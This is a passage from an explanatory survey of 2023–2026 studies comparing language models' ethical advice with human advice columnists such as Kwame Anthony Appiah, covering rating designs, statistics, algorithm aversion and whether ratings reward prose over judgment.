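# Studies of the quality of language models' ethical and strategic advice, 2023–2026

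## What a study of a model's advice can measure

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have asked language models for advice about their spouses, friends, jobs and firms. In 2023, psychologists, philosophers and management scholars began to test how good that advice is. Most of them asked readers to score a model's advice and a person's advice on the same problem. Readers often scored the model's advice as high as the person's, or higher. Researchers disagree about what those scores show, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they were trying to measure.

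### One letter, two replies

In the summer of 2023, The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions, printed a letter from a 44-year-old man who lived on a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. He and his spouse had been together for fifteen years and married for ten, and the spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, believed he was a consultant. He had often said that his income was secure and the spouse did not need to work, but the spouse loved the job. His family thought he should keep quiet about the money. He asked whether he should tell his spouse.

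Appiah urged the man to confess to his spouse and warned him not to "expect an easy ride." The spouse would have reason to wonder what else he had hidden. Appiah also suggested a couples counsellor, according to YourTango's *Man Asks How To Confess To His Spouse*.

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) of the Wharton School gave the same letter to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The reply begins with trust as the foundation of a relationship, then offers the man the excuse that he may have wanted his spouse to love him and not his money. The main reason for telling the spouse comes in the third paragraph, which states that the secrecy has denied the spouse the chance to make informed decisions about their shared life, including how hard to work. The reply ends with the encouragement that the spouse's love grew without any knowledge of the fund.

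Each reply contains a verdict (tell or don't), a justification (the reasons) and advice (what to do next and what to be ready for). The verdicts agree, although GPT-4's is only implied by its description of the conversation as "inevitable." The advice differs considerably. Appiah proposed a counsellor and bracing oneself, while GPT-4's text contains reassurance but no practical step beyond the conversation itself. GPT-4's justification also has a weakness that someone checking only the verdict would miss. It includes the suggestion that the spouse might have worked less "knowing there was a safety net," but the man had been telling the spouse for years that there was one.

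*The Bourgeois Morality of ‘The Ethicist’* (Current Affairs, 2024) recounts that Appiah wants to show readers how to think about the questions in their lives as well as answer them. Some researchers collect only verdicts, and others collect a verdict with a reason. Those who work from advice columns usually have readers give one score to a text that combines a verdict, reasons, and guidance on how to think about the question. A good result on one of these parts doesn't show that the others are good.

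### Four measures

Perceived quality is the easiest thing to measure, since researchers can just show people the advice and ask how good it is. Terwiesch and Meincke asked raters to imagine that they were the person with the problem and to score the advice's usefulness from 1 to 7. The people who wrote the letters would have been better judges, but the column's letters are anonymous, and one judge per letter would have produced almost no data. The researchers treated usefulness as a single quality but conceded that it probably isn't, since a reply can be compassionate without being actionable. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) asked which of two answers was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall.

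Scores of this kind, and readers' choices between pieces of advice, make up *rated preference*. The Wharton researchers told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that they were testing whether GPT could create useful ethical advice, with usefulness judged by the raters. *Judgment quality* is how good the advice is by a standard other than the reader's liking. The remaining three measures are meant to assess judgment quality in different ways.

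A study can measure how closely a model's advice agrees with a standard. The standard can be a known answer, as in arithmetic, a rubric (a list of points that experts write in advance for scoring replies), or majority opinion. *Moral Machine*, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put such choices to models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and estimated how much each attribute of the potential victims raises their chance of being spared. In the human responses, that chance is 0.6, or 60 percentage points, higher for people than for pets, and the closer a model's figure is to this, the more closely it agrees with the public. Because the public can be wrong, this agreement shows how typical a model's choices are, and it measures the quality of the model's judgment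 only if one trusts the majority.

A psychological test can also serve as the standard. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 the Moral Competence Test fifty times each. In the test, the model scores arguments for and against a course of action. Each argument belongs to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, so the result will mean little to anyone who rejects those stages.

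A study can measure consistency without an outside standard of correctness. The researcher asks the same question again, or rewords it without changing the problem, and checks whether the verdict changes. If one reply advises the man to confess and another advises him to keep quiet, at least one is wrong, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which. Consistent replies can still be wrong, though. Most of the rating studies cannot detect inconsistency because they used only one reply to each question. Terwiesch and Meincke generated one reply per letter, and Howe and colleagues always took the first.

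The last of the four measures is the outcome for people who follow the advice, such as whether the marriage survives after the man tells his spouse. To measure outcomes, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with others who got different advice or none. They also have to separate whether people follow the advice from whether they are better off for it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* covers whether people follow advice, along with consistency. Outcomes come closest to what an advice-seeker cares about, but they are the rarest of the four measures, presumably because they take the most work to collect.

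### Why researchers turned to ratings

Factual advice can be tested against known answers. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that developers can test a cancer-detection system for safety and reduce its risks, but that it is much less clear how to test a chatbot that gives moral advice. Terwiesch and Meincke argue that because most ethical dilemmas have no unique best solution, one should measure how useful the advice seems to the person with the dilemma.

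Experts might be able to supply the missing answers. A professional medical ethicist trained an early system called MedEthEx in a similar way, by giving the right response to each of a series of cases, and the program worked out a rule that reproduced her judgments. It needed one definitive response per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists do disagree about cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks.

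Strategic advice is hard to score for a different reason. A decision such as entering a market eventually has a public result, but that result can take years to appear and is a noisy measure of whether the decision was good. The firm makes the choice only once, rivals and luck affect what follows, and nobody sees what the other choice would have brought.

Without right answers to score against, studies have relied on ratings, which aren't necessarily a good substitute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, accepted that dilemmas typically lack right answers but called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average verdict of crowd workers reading quickly is more reliable than the considered one of the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah. His objection is strongest when a study uses ratings to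 measure the quality of judgment, and weaker when it uses them only to report what readers find useful.

### How researchers design the comparison

In *blind rating*, raters don't learn whether a human or a model wrote the text. To keep raters from guessing, Howe and colleagues cut giveaways such as "I am a chatbot." Terwiesch and Meincke showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style sample and adjusted the instructions until its replies matched his in length and paragraphing (323 words on average against his 343). Some students and experts still wrote to say they suspected a machine was involved.

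A labelled design names the source above each text, usually to detect *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human advice over equally good advice from a machine. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, split 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the letters and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. Another read both replies with the sources named, and the third read both without. The researchers acknowledge that the first group chose an adviser while the other two chose the more useful text, so a difference between them may come partly from the change of question. The comparison between named and hidden sources avoids this problem because both groups answered the same question.

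Researchers can also give advice a false label. In one experiment of *Me vs. the machine?*, the researchers told participants that another participant had written ChatGPT's advice. Another option is to have raters guess the source. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people where a justification came from and whether they agreed with it, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the true source from that of the believed source. Similarly, in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians rated replies by GPT-4 and by experts in a Swedish newspaper column without knowing which was which.

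A *moral Turing test* measures whether people can tell a machine's moral judgments from a human's. A machine can fail it by giving noticeably better judgments, so the philosopher Colin Allen and his co-authors proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose responses are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions on the same people in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Participants compared the quality of the passages before anyone had mentioned a computer, so that the mention could not influence their comparisons, and then guessed the source.

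Raters can score one text at a time or make a *pairwise choice*, picking the better of two pieces of advice on the same problem. Terwiesch and Meincke used both methods. Single ratings show whether advice is good in absolute terms, but averaging them penalizes advice that divides people. Terwiesch and Meincke note that someone with a dilemma might get more from two replies that score 1 and 7 than from one that everyone scores 5. Pairwise choice can detect small preferences that a seven-point scale misses, but it doesn't show whether either reply is good, because raters pick one even when both are poor.

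Researchers usually analyse pairwise choices with a logistic regression, which estimates a coefficient B. In the simplest case B is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the model's advice, and the preference share P follows from it:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−B)

If B is 0, P is 50% and raters have no preference. The odds ratio here is the odds of picking the model's advice divided by even odds, which equals e^B. Meincke and colleagues report B = 0.29 for the blind choices in their pilot study, which gives an odds ratio of 1.34 and a P of 57%. The ends of the confidence interval, 0.01 and 0.58, convert to 50% and 64%, a range from practically no preference to a fairly clear one.

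These regressions usually include random intercepts, which allow for some raters leaning towards the model throughout and some letters suiting it better. P then describes a typical rater on a typical letter and can differ slightly from the raw count. When the regression also has a term for an experimental condition, such as a label, that term's coefficient is a shift in the log odds, so it has to be added to the intercept before the formula gives a share.

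The choice of raters matters as much as the arithmetic. Researchers can recruit hundreds of laypeople through online platforms, but only small numbers of experts. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited thirteen academics, four pastors and a rabbi, mostly through their own networks, and paid them $250 each. Lay raters can miss potential harms that experts notice. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients and physicians rated the same 100 ChatGPT answers. Sixteen of the answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician, but the patients found these as useful as the rest.

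Studies also differ in whose advice they compare with the model's. Aharoni and colleagues took their human passages from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, then kept the best answer to each question. Those answers are easier to beat than Appiah's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with Appiah on 50 dilemmas with 900 raters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Even that study used only Appiah's printed answers, which run to a few hundred words and were written without a chance to ask the letter writer anything.

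When a study uses published columns, the columnist's answers may also have been in the model's training data. Terwiesch and Meincke avoided this problem by using letters from May to August 2023, well after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Howe and colleagues used questions from as far back as November 2019. Meincke and colleagues raise the same concern about the columns that Dillion and colleagues used, some of which date from the period covered by GPT-4o's training data.

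### The main studies and the age of their models

| Year | Study | Model tested | Human comparison | Raters | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Terwiesch and Meincke | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Appiah, 20 letters | 100 online, 90 MBA students, 18 experts | Usefulness score or pairwise choice, blind |
| 2023 | Howe and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Ten advice columns, 50 questions | 404 and 401 online | Pairwise choice on five qualities, blind |
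| 2024 | Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Selected undergraduate answers, 10 acts | 286 US adults | Pairwise choice, blind, then guess at the source |
| 2025 | Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | Appiah, 50 dilemmas | 900 online | Ratings of several qualities, blind |
| 2026 | Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | Appiah, 20 letters | 187 lay, MBA and expert raters; then 642 online | Usefulness score and pairwise choice, blind and labelled |

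Every study in the table measures perceived quality, and every model in it belongs to the GPT-4 generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began rolling out its current flagship, which it announced in *GPT-6 Astra*, in September 2026. By OpenAI's numbering, the models in these studies are two generations behind those on sale in late 2026, and GPT-3.5, which some other researchers tested, is three generations behind.

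A recently published study may evaluate an older model's advice. The article by Meincke and colleagues came out in March 2026, but the advice in it comes from GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the experiments ran in 2023 and 2025, and the researchers said they would be curious whether the results would change if they ran them again now. A newer model might give better advice or might only be better at pleasing raters, and repeating the same blind ratings could not show which.

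## The view that models give moral advice of expert quality

Some of the researchers who ran these comparisons concluded that a language model can already match an expert on moral questions. Terwiesch and Meincke wrote that GPT-4 could generate ethical advice "at New York Times level quality." Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, went further in an interview with Scientific American. He credited language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations," arguing that a person has time for only so many books and social experiences, while a model basically knows the internet.

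Many philosophers would object that moral judgment requires the ability to feel joy and to suffer. Terwiesch and Meincke grant that GPT-4 doesn't understand human feelings, but answer that only the output matters for their purpose. They compare GPT-4 to the epidemiological models of the Covid-19 pandemic, which did not understand death but still helped governments set health policy. Experiments can test whether GPT-4's replies are as useful as the columnist's, at least if usefulness means what readers find useful.

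### Against ordinary people

The easiest comparison for a model is with people who have no special training in ethics. Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages, each pair explaining why one act was or wasn't wrong. A philosophy student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man's "intentions were wrong from the beginning." GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and added that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. Nobody doubts that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly comparing justifications. The passages also contain no advice, since nobody in these scenarios is asking what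 to do.

Participants answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more, and could express no preference. Each question's score, summed over the ten pairs, could range from −10 (GPT-4 every time) to +10 (the student every time). The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.40 for rationality, −2.10 for agreement and −1.54 for trustworthiness. Participants also rated GPT-4 as fairer, more virtuous and the better person. The differences on compassion (average 0.01), emotion and bias weren't statistically significant.

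An average of −2.10 means that people agreed with GPT-4's passage about two more times in ten than with the student's, for example six times against four, which is a modest lead. The researchers call the overall effect large (r = −0.64), but r here measures how uniformly participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much.

Only seven of the 286 participants guessed that a machine was involved before they were told that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Once told, 80% identified the computer's passage more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the moral Turing test but failed the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they seemed better, though participants mostly mentioned word choice and length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the human ones, and the published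 reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the preference for GPT-4's passages to style.

Aharoni and colleagues don't hold this view, although their result is among the most cited in its favour. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy will act on questionable advice from it.

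Dillion and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an older model. According to The Decoder, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by other participants. They also agreed with the model's assessments more often. The differences were small, but they suggest that the preference didn't begin with GPT-4.

### Against professional columnists

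Comparing a model with undergraduates doesn't test whether its advice is of expert quality, and professionals are harder to beat when they make a full effort. Howe and colleagues objected that earlier studies had not given professionals the chance to make one. In one comparison of medical answers, readers preferred GPT-3.5's to physicians', but the physicians had written 52 words on average and concentrated on the medical facts. Howe and colleagues thought advice columns would be a fairer test because columnists are expected to show empathy.

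The study took five random questions from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist, and gave them to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on 14 June 2023. The prompt only asked for a response to the question, with no role, style sample or instruction to be kind. Each participant read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and chose between them on each of five qualities.

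ChatGPT won on all five qualities. But its answers in this first survey averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so readers may have preferred them for their length. For the second survey, Howe and colleagues asked ChatGPT to stay under the length of the printed answer to each question, and its answers averaged 143 words against the columnists' 142. ChatGPT again won on all five. The test statistics imply that about 73% of participants in the second survey thought its answer the better one, and that the share favoring it on the other qualities ranged from about 69% for empathy to 77% for completeness. These margins are much wider than in any of the comparisons with Appiah alone.

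The two surveys are strong evidence that readers preferred ChatGPT's answers and that length wasn't the only reason, but they are weaker evidence of moral expertise. Only five of the fifty questions came from The Ethicist, and the other columns cover topics such as manners and office life, where nobody claims that the columnist is a moral philosopher. About eight people saw each question, which is too few to tell whether ChatGPT did as well against Appiah as against Miss Manners.

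Dillion and colleagues tested this view directly. The Decoder reports that their 900 raters scored GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which they thought could explain part of its lead, though not all of it.

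The title of this paper changed between the preprint and the journal. The preprint's title was that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance," and the published title is that an AI language model "rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise." The preprint's title ranks the guidance itself, but the 900 raters supplied preferences. "Rivals" is, if anything, a modest word for a model that scored higher on almost every measure. The addition of "perceived" is more important because it limits the claim to how the advice looked to readers.

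### In front of experts

All the raters so far were members of the public, who might miss a subtle ethical issue or a flaw in the reasoning, as Meincke and colleagues point out. In their pilot study, they therefore gave the same twenty letters from The Ethicist, with the replies by Appiah and GPT-4, to people who should be better at spotting such problems.

The pilot had three panels: 100 people recruited online, a group of Wharton MBA students, and the academics and clergy. The researchers invited 18 of these experts, and 17 responded. Six of them scored single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7. The other eleven saw both replies to a letter and picked the more useful one. The table combines averages and counts from the working paper with shares calculated from the regressions in the later article.

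| Panel | Average usefulness, Appiah | Average usefulness, GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 | Estimated share for GPT-4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 | 61% (53% to 67%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 | 51% (43% to 60%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 | 55% (34% to 75%) |

Each panel gave the two advisers nearly identical usefulness scores. The experts gave 37% of the replies a 6 or a 7, so the similar scores don't mean that they thought both advisers were bad. When raters had to choose between the two, the online participants preferred GPT-4. The other two panels also leaned toward GPT-4, but their preferences were not statistically significant.

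Terwiesch and Meincke anticipated the objection that random answers would also have produced a tie. They replied that the online participants, the group most likely to answer at random, had spent 20 to 29 minutes on the task and were the only group with a clear preference. Almost all the experts had written to say how hard it was to guess which replies came from a machine. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that there were enough raters.

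### Why no difference isn't equality

The experts are the panel that matters most for a claim about expert quality. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke called them "probably the gold standard." The regression for their choices gives B = 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 1.10. As before, the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^−B) turns each figure into a share:

- For the estimate, e^−0.21 is 0.81, and 1 / 1.81 is 55%.
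- For the lower end, e^0.67 is 1.95, and 1 / 2.95 is 34%.
- For the upper end, e^−1.10 is 0.33, and 1 / 1.33 is 75%.

So the data are compatible with experts preferring Appiah about two times in three, and also with their preferring GPT-4 three times in four. Either preference would mean that experts did not consider the two advisers equal.

Eleven people made all 110 choices, ten each on average, which is partly why the interval is so wide. If one pastor likes Appiah's manner, that affects all of his choices, so his tenth choice adds much less information than a new expert's first. If 110 different experts had each made one independent choice and split 61 to 49, the interval would have run from about 46% to 65%, which still includes 50%. Howe and colleagues calculated before their first survey that they would need 387 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.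 By the same kind of calculation, detecting a preference of 55%, the experts' result, takes nearly 800 independent choices.

A test that finds no significant difference shows only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. To show equality or near equality, researchers have to decide beforehand what range of results would count, such as 45% to 55%, and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. The experts' interval is about four times too wide to fit, and the MBA students' interval also extends outside the range.

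The usefulness scores come closer to supporting this view. Over all three panels, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with an interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. If a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to matter, it is fair to conclude that these raters, taken together, found GPT-4's advice no worse. But most of the 811 scores came from the online participants, and 60 came from the six experts. Assuming the experts' scores are independent and split evenly between GPT-4 and Appiah, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points either way.

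Meincke and colleagues attribute the experts' non-significant result to the small sample. Yet they write in the same article that their pilot and main experiment together established that human experts judge the model's advice to be as valuable as an expert's. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a small panel of experts, reading blind, found GPT-4's replies useful and showed no clear preference for Appiah's. That is still surprising for a model from March 2023, since one might have expected the experts to choose Appiah's replies nine times in ten.

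### Whether people will take the advice

People who prefer a chatbot's answers don't necessarily want a chatbot as an adviser. Participants in a study by Howe and colleagues preferred ChatGPT's answers, but when asked whom they would want to answer a dilemma of their own, 77% of the first sample and 85% of the second chose a human. They didn't know which answers ChatGPT had written, and their guesses were no better than chance. Howe and colleagues wondered whether participants would have been more open to a machine if told which answers it had written.

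The journal reviewed and accepted the plan for Meincke and colleagues' main experiment in September 2024, before the researchers gathered the data. This format, called a registered report, left them less room to pick hypotheses that fit the results. Each of the 642 participants saw five of the twenty letters. The first group chose an adviser without reading any advice, the second read both replies with the sources named, and the third read both without knowing the sources.

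Participants chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters in the first group, 46.8% in the second, where they could see both the advice and its source, and 53.7% in the third. Both increases are statistically significant, with coefficients of 0.96 (interval 0.72 to 1.21) and 0.32 (0.10 to 0.55). The first group's intercept is −1.11, which corresponds to a 25% chance of choosing the AI for a typical person and letter. Adding 0.96 gives −0.15, or 46%.

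Meincke and colleagues had predicted both steps. They theorize that earlier studies found such strong algorithm aversion partly because participants got either no actual advice or a bare recommendation from a machine that couldn't explain it. A language model writes out its reasons in ordinary language, so a reader can inspect them before deciding whether to follow the advice.

The first increase, from 27% to 47%, is the larger one, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect the change of question, from which adviser people wanted to which text was more useful. Someone could consistently find GPT-4's text more useful and still prefer to ask a person, as Howe's participants did. The registered plan had also worded the question about the texts a little differently. The researchers report that a programming error kept their planned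 attention checks from running, which may have added noise.

The second step avoids this problem. Naming the source lowered GPT-4's share of choices by about seven percentage points, and this gap is the algorithm aversion. The article's abstract also applies the term to the blind result, describing algorithm aversion as "further reduced to 46.3%," the share of choices that went to the human expert. But people who chose Appiah's reply without knowing which text came from a machine just liked it more, so their choices can't show an aversion to machines.

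The usefulness scores suggest where some of that gap comes from. When the sources were named, participants gave Appiah's advice about 5.18 on average and GPT-4's 4.90. Without the names, Appiah's average fell to 4.94 and GPT-4's rose to 5.05. Appiah's drop was larger than GPT-4's gain, which wasn't statistically significant on its own. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be extra credit that people give a human expert. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is tentative.

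Online participants in the pilot picked GPT-4's reply about 60% of the time. In the blind comparison of the much larger main experiment, which recruited from the same platform and used the same twenty letters, the figure was 53.7%, and the blind usefulness scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.08). The larger sample deserves more weight, and it suggests near-parity with a slight preference for GPT-4.

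### Four letters on which seeing the advice didn't help

For sixteen of the twenty letters, seeing the advice either raised the share who chose the AI or made no clear difference. For the other four, it lowered the share by more than sampling error would explain. Meincke and colleagues describe two of these four. One is about whether people who put their things on the beach early and then leave may keep the spot, or whether others can move their gear. The other is about whether it is right to pay admission to a historic site with links to the Confederacy. The article gives only the numbers of the remaining two. If its numbering matches the working paper's, as it does for the first two, they concern a father who wonders whether he paid the right reward for the return of his stolen bike, and a department chair who wonders about using ChatGPT for administrative work.

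The researchers noticed that these letters are less emotional than, for example, the ones about infidelity, and that Appiah had told each of the four writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's replies were more abstract. Both observations came after the fact and rest on four letters, so they are only a hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledge.

The hypothesis is plausible, though. Someone asking whether to move a stranger's towel mostly wants a verdict, so a reply that surveys the considerations gives them little help. Someone in a painful marriage may find the same kind of survey useful. But clear directives can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4's reply to the man with the secret trust fund offered no practical step beyond having the conversation, and his letter isn't among the four. People may also have been more willing to consult an AI about small practical questions to begin with, so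 its share would have had more room to fall once they saw the replies. A question about the proper use of ChatGPT might be the best example.

These letters are an awkward exception for people who hold this view, because expertise would be easiest to recognise in them. Averages over twenty letters, most of them about family, friendship or money, don't show how the result depends on the kind of question.

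### The conclusion and its assumptions

Meincke and colleagues conclude that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality, and that the remaining question is "Will humans trust it?" They see a lot to gain from such advice. Terwiesch and Meincke had in mind the many decisions in which nobody consults an ethicist because it would cost too much or take too long, and weren't proposing to replace ethics consultants. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that everyone now has access to the best ethical advice at any time, and can ask for it from the perspective of a liberal, a conservative or the pope.

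If it is settled that models give moral advice of expert quality, people's distrust of that advice becomes an obstacle to remove. Meincke and colleagues suggest that an organization could show people the model's reasoning next to a human expert's and reveal the sources afterwards. They add that this raises hard questions about disclosure and manipulation. Those questions are much harder if the quality isn't settled, because then initially hiding the source withholds a useful warning.

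Other research suggests that people may be influenced by a language model's moral advice even when they say they don't trust the model. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models in everyday moral dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues, who used two GPT-3.5 models, found that people agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, participants agreed more with the models' judgments and reasons than with the human ones, and tended to think that the ones they accepted were human. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people have less trust in an AI that makes utilitarian decisions,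 which aim at the best total outcome even at a cost to someone, and also expect AI to be more utilitarian. If people can be persuaded by a model they don't trust, waiting for trust to grow would be the wrong way to judge when its advice starts to matter.

The move from quality to trust also depends on several assumptions that the experiments didn't test. The largest is that readers can tell sound advice from unsound. Meincke and colleagues define advice quality as perceived usefulness and preference between the two texts, so GPT-4's advice is of expert quality if raters like it as much as the expert's, and the results largely show that they do. Anyone who uses "quality" to mean soundness also needs the assumption about readers. The expert panel was supposed to support that assumption but was too small.

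A second assumption is that raters can judge advice on the letter writers' behalf. Unlike the man with the trust fund, a participant who reads his letter among several others doesn't know whether his spouse would forgive him, and loses nothing if the advice is bad.

The comparison also judges an expert by a printed column. Terwiesch and Meincke say that they evaluated Appiah's writing in the New York Times, not his ability to advise people, and that giving ethical advice involves much more than the column contains. "Expert quality" in these studies therefore means the quality of a printed reply, and matching that is a real achievement but a smaller one than the phrase suggests.

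Finally, the raters judged the content of the advice and its wording together. Meincke and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for research that separates a model's advice from its ability to express it smoothly and persuasively. In the earlier working paper, Terwiesch and Meincke suspected that GPT-4's strong ratings might come from its training on human feedback, which probably rewarded agreeable and uncontroversial text. Appiah gave Terwiesch a similar explanation by email after the study, saying he thought the model was persuasive and had found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he agrees.

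## The view that ratings reward the writing more than the judgment

Some researchers think that ratings of models' moral advice largely reflect how well the advice is written. Readers can judge advice only through the words on the page, so if two advisers reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, the better writer will probably get the higher score. An adviser with poor judgment who writes well may even tie with one who has good judgment but writes plainly. On this view, the ratings accurately reflect what readers liked, which was mostly the prose.

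Suppose that a rater's score depends on the quality of the judgment, J, and the quality of the writing, W, with weights a and b. The gap between the model's average score and the human's is then

ΔS = a·ΔJ + b·ΔW

A rating study measures only ΔS, the overall difference in ratings. In the Wharton pilot, ΔS was close to zero. This could mean that GPT-4 and Appiah were equal in both judgment and writing, or that one's better writing offset the other's better judgment. Recruiting more raters would measure ΔS more precisely but wouldn't separate the effects of judgment and writing.

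Several features of a model's prose could plausibly raise W. A long reply can include more considerations, which makes it look thorough even if the extra ones don't bear on the case. A balanced reply gives few readers anything to object to. Readers can mistake a confident tone for competence, and fluent sentences are easy to follow and perhaps easy to agree with. For example, GPT-4's smooth sentence about the trust-fund spouse and the safety net contradicted the letter, and a rater who was enjoying the prose could easily have missed that.

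Hardly anyone disputes that the writing adds something to the score. Dillion and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4o outscored Appiah, thought the model's more positive and more moral language explained part of its lead. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the writing accounts for most or all of a model's advantage.

One objection to treating the writing as a distortion is that good writing is part of good advice, since someone in distress may take in a kind, well-ordered reply and ignore a blunt one. The objection is fair if a study measures usefulness, as Terwiesch and Meincke set out to do. But it doesn't support the conclusion that a model has an expert's moral judgment, because good prose also makes bad advice easier to take in.

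### The reply to the moral Turing test

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a November 2025 reply in Scientific Reports to Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, states the strong version of this view in its title. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarize the reply as claiming that specialized language and advanced psycholinguistic features can predispose people to see artificial agents as morally superior. Aharoni and one of his co-authors, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, responded in the same journal.

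The original experiment did not rule out this claim, because GPT-4's answers and the students' still differed in length, vocabulary, tone and sentence structure after editing. GPT-4's first answers were much longer, so Aharoni and colleagues told it to answer as directly as possible in at most 600 characters. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion," which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. They made no other changes because they wanted to test the kind of text that people get from a chatbot.

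The passages also differed in content, which makes the reply's claim hard to prove. In the passage on the armed robbery, the student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man "whether or not he pulled the trigger" and assumes that the victim was hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention. GPT-4's passage gives two separate reasons, sticks to the facts of the scenario and sounds more learned. A reader who prefers it could be responding to the reasons, the diction or both, and ten pairs of passages in which the two vary together can't show which.

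Some patterns in the data fit the style argument. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, which a reader might well infer from diction, and less than half as large for whether the author was more virtuous or a better person. The answers to the ten questions also correlated strongly enough (a reliability of 0.82) for the researchers to average them into a single score. Raters may therefore have formed one general impression of each passage and answered all the questions from it (a halo effect), although a passage that really was better would produce the same correlation.

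Participants also preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral wrongs than on the breaches of convention, with median scores of −0.90 and −0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favour GPT-4. This counts against the view that polish alone produced the preference, because polish should have helped a passage about wearing a T-shirt to a funeral about as much as one about an armed robbery. This evidence isn't decisive either, since a violent act gives GPT-4 more chances to use words like "rights" and "autonomy."

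Aharoni and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content, because people use word choice to work out what a passage means and therefore how good it is. "Personal autonomy," for example, is both an educated phrase and a reason. They suggest matching the passages more closely on length, or having participants judge illustrations of the moral responses instead of text. The first is practical, but it's hard to see how an illustration could express most of the reasons people give for a moral judgment.

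### An experiment that changed the style

Garcia and colleagues came closer to testing the argument by rewriting a model's answers to look human. They used sixty scenarios from earlier research in moral psychology. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

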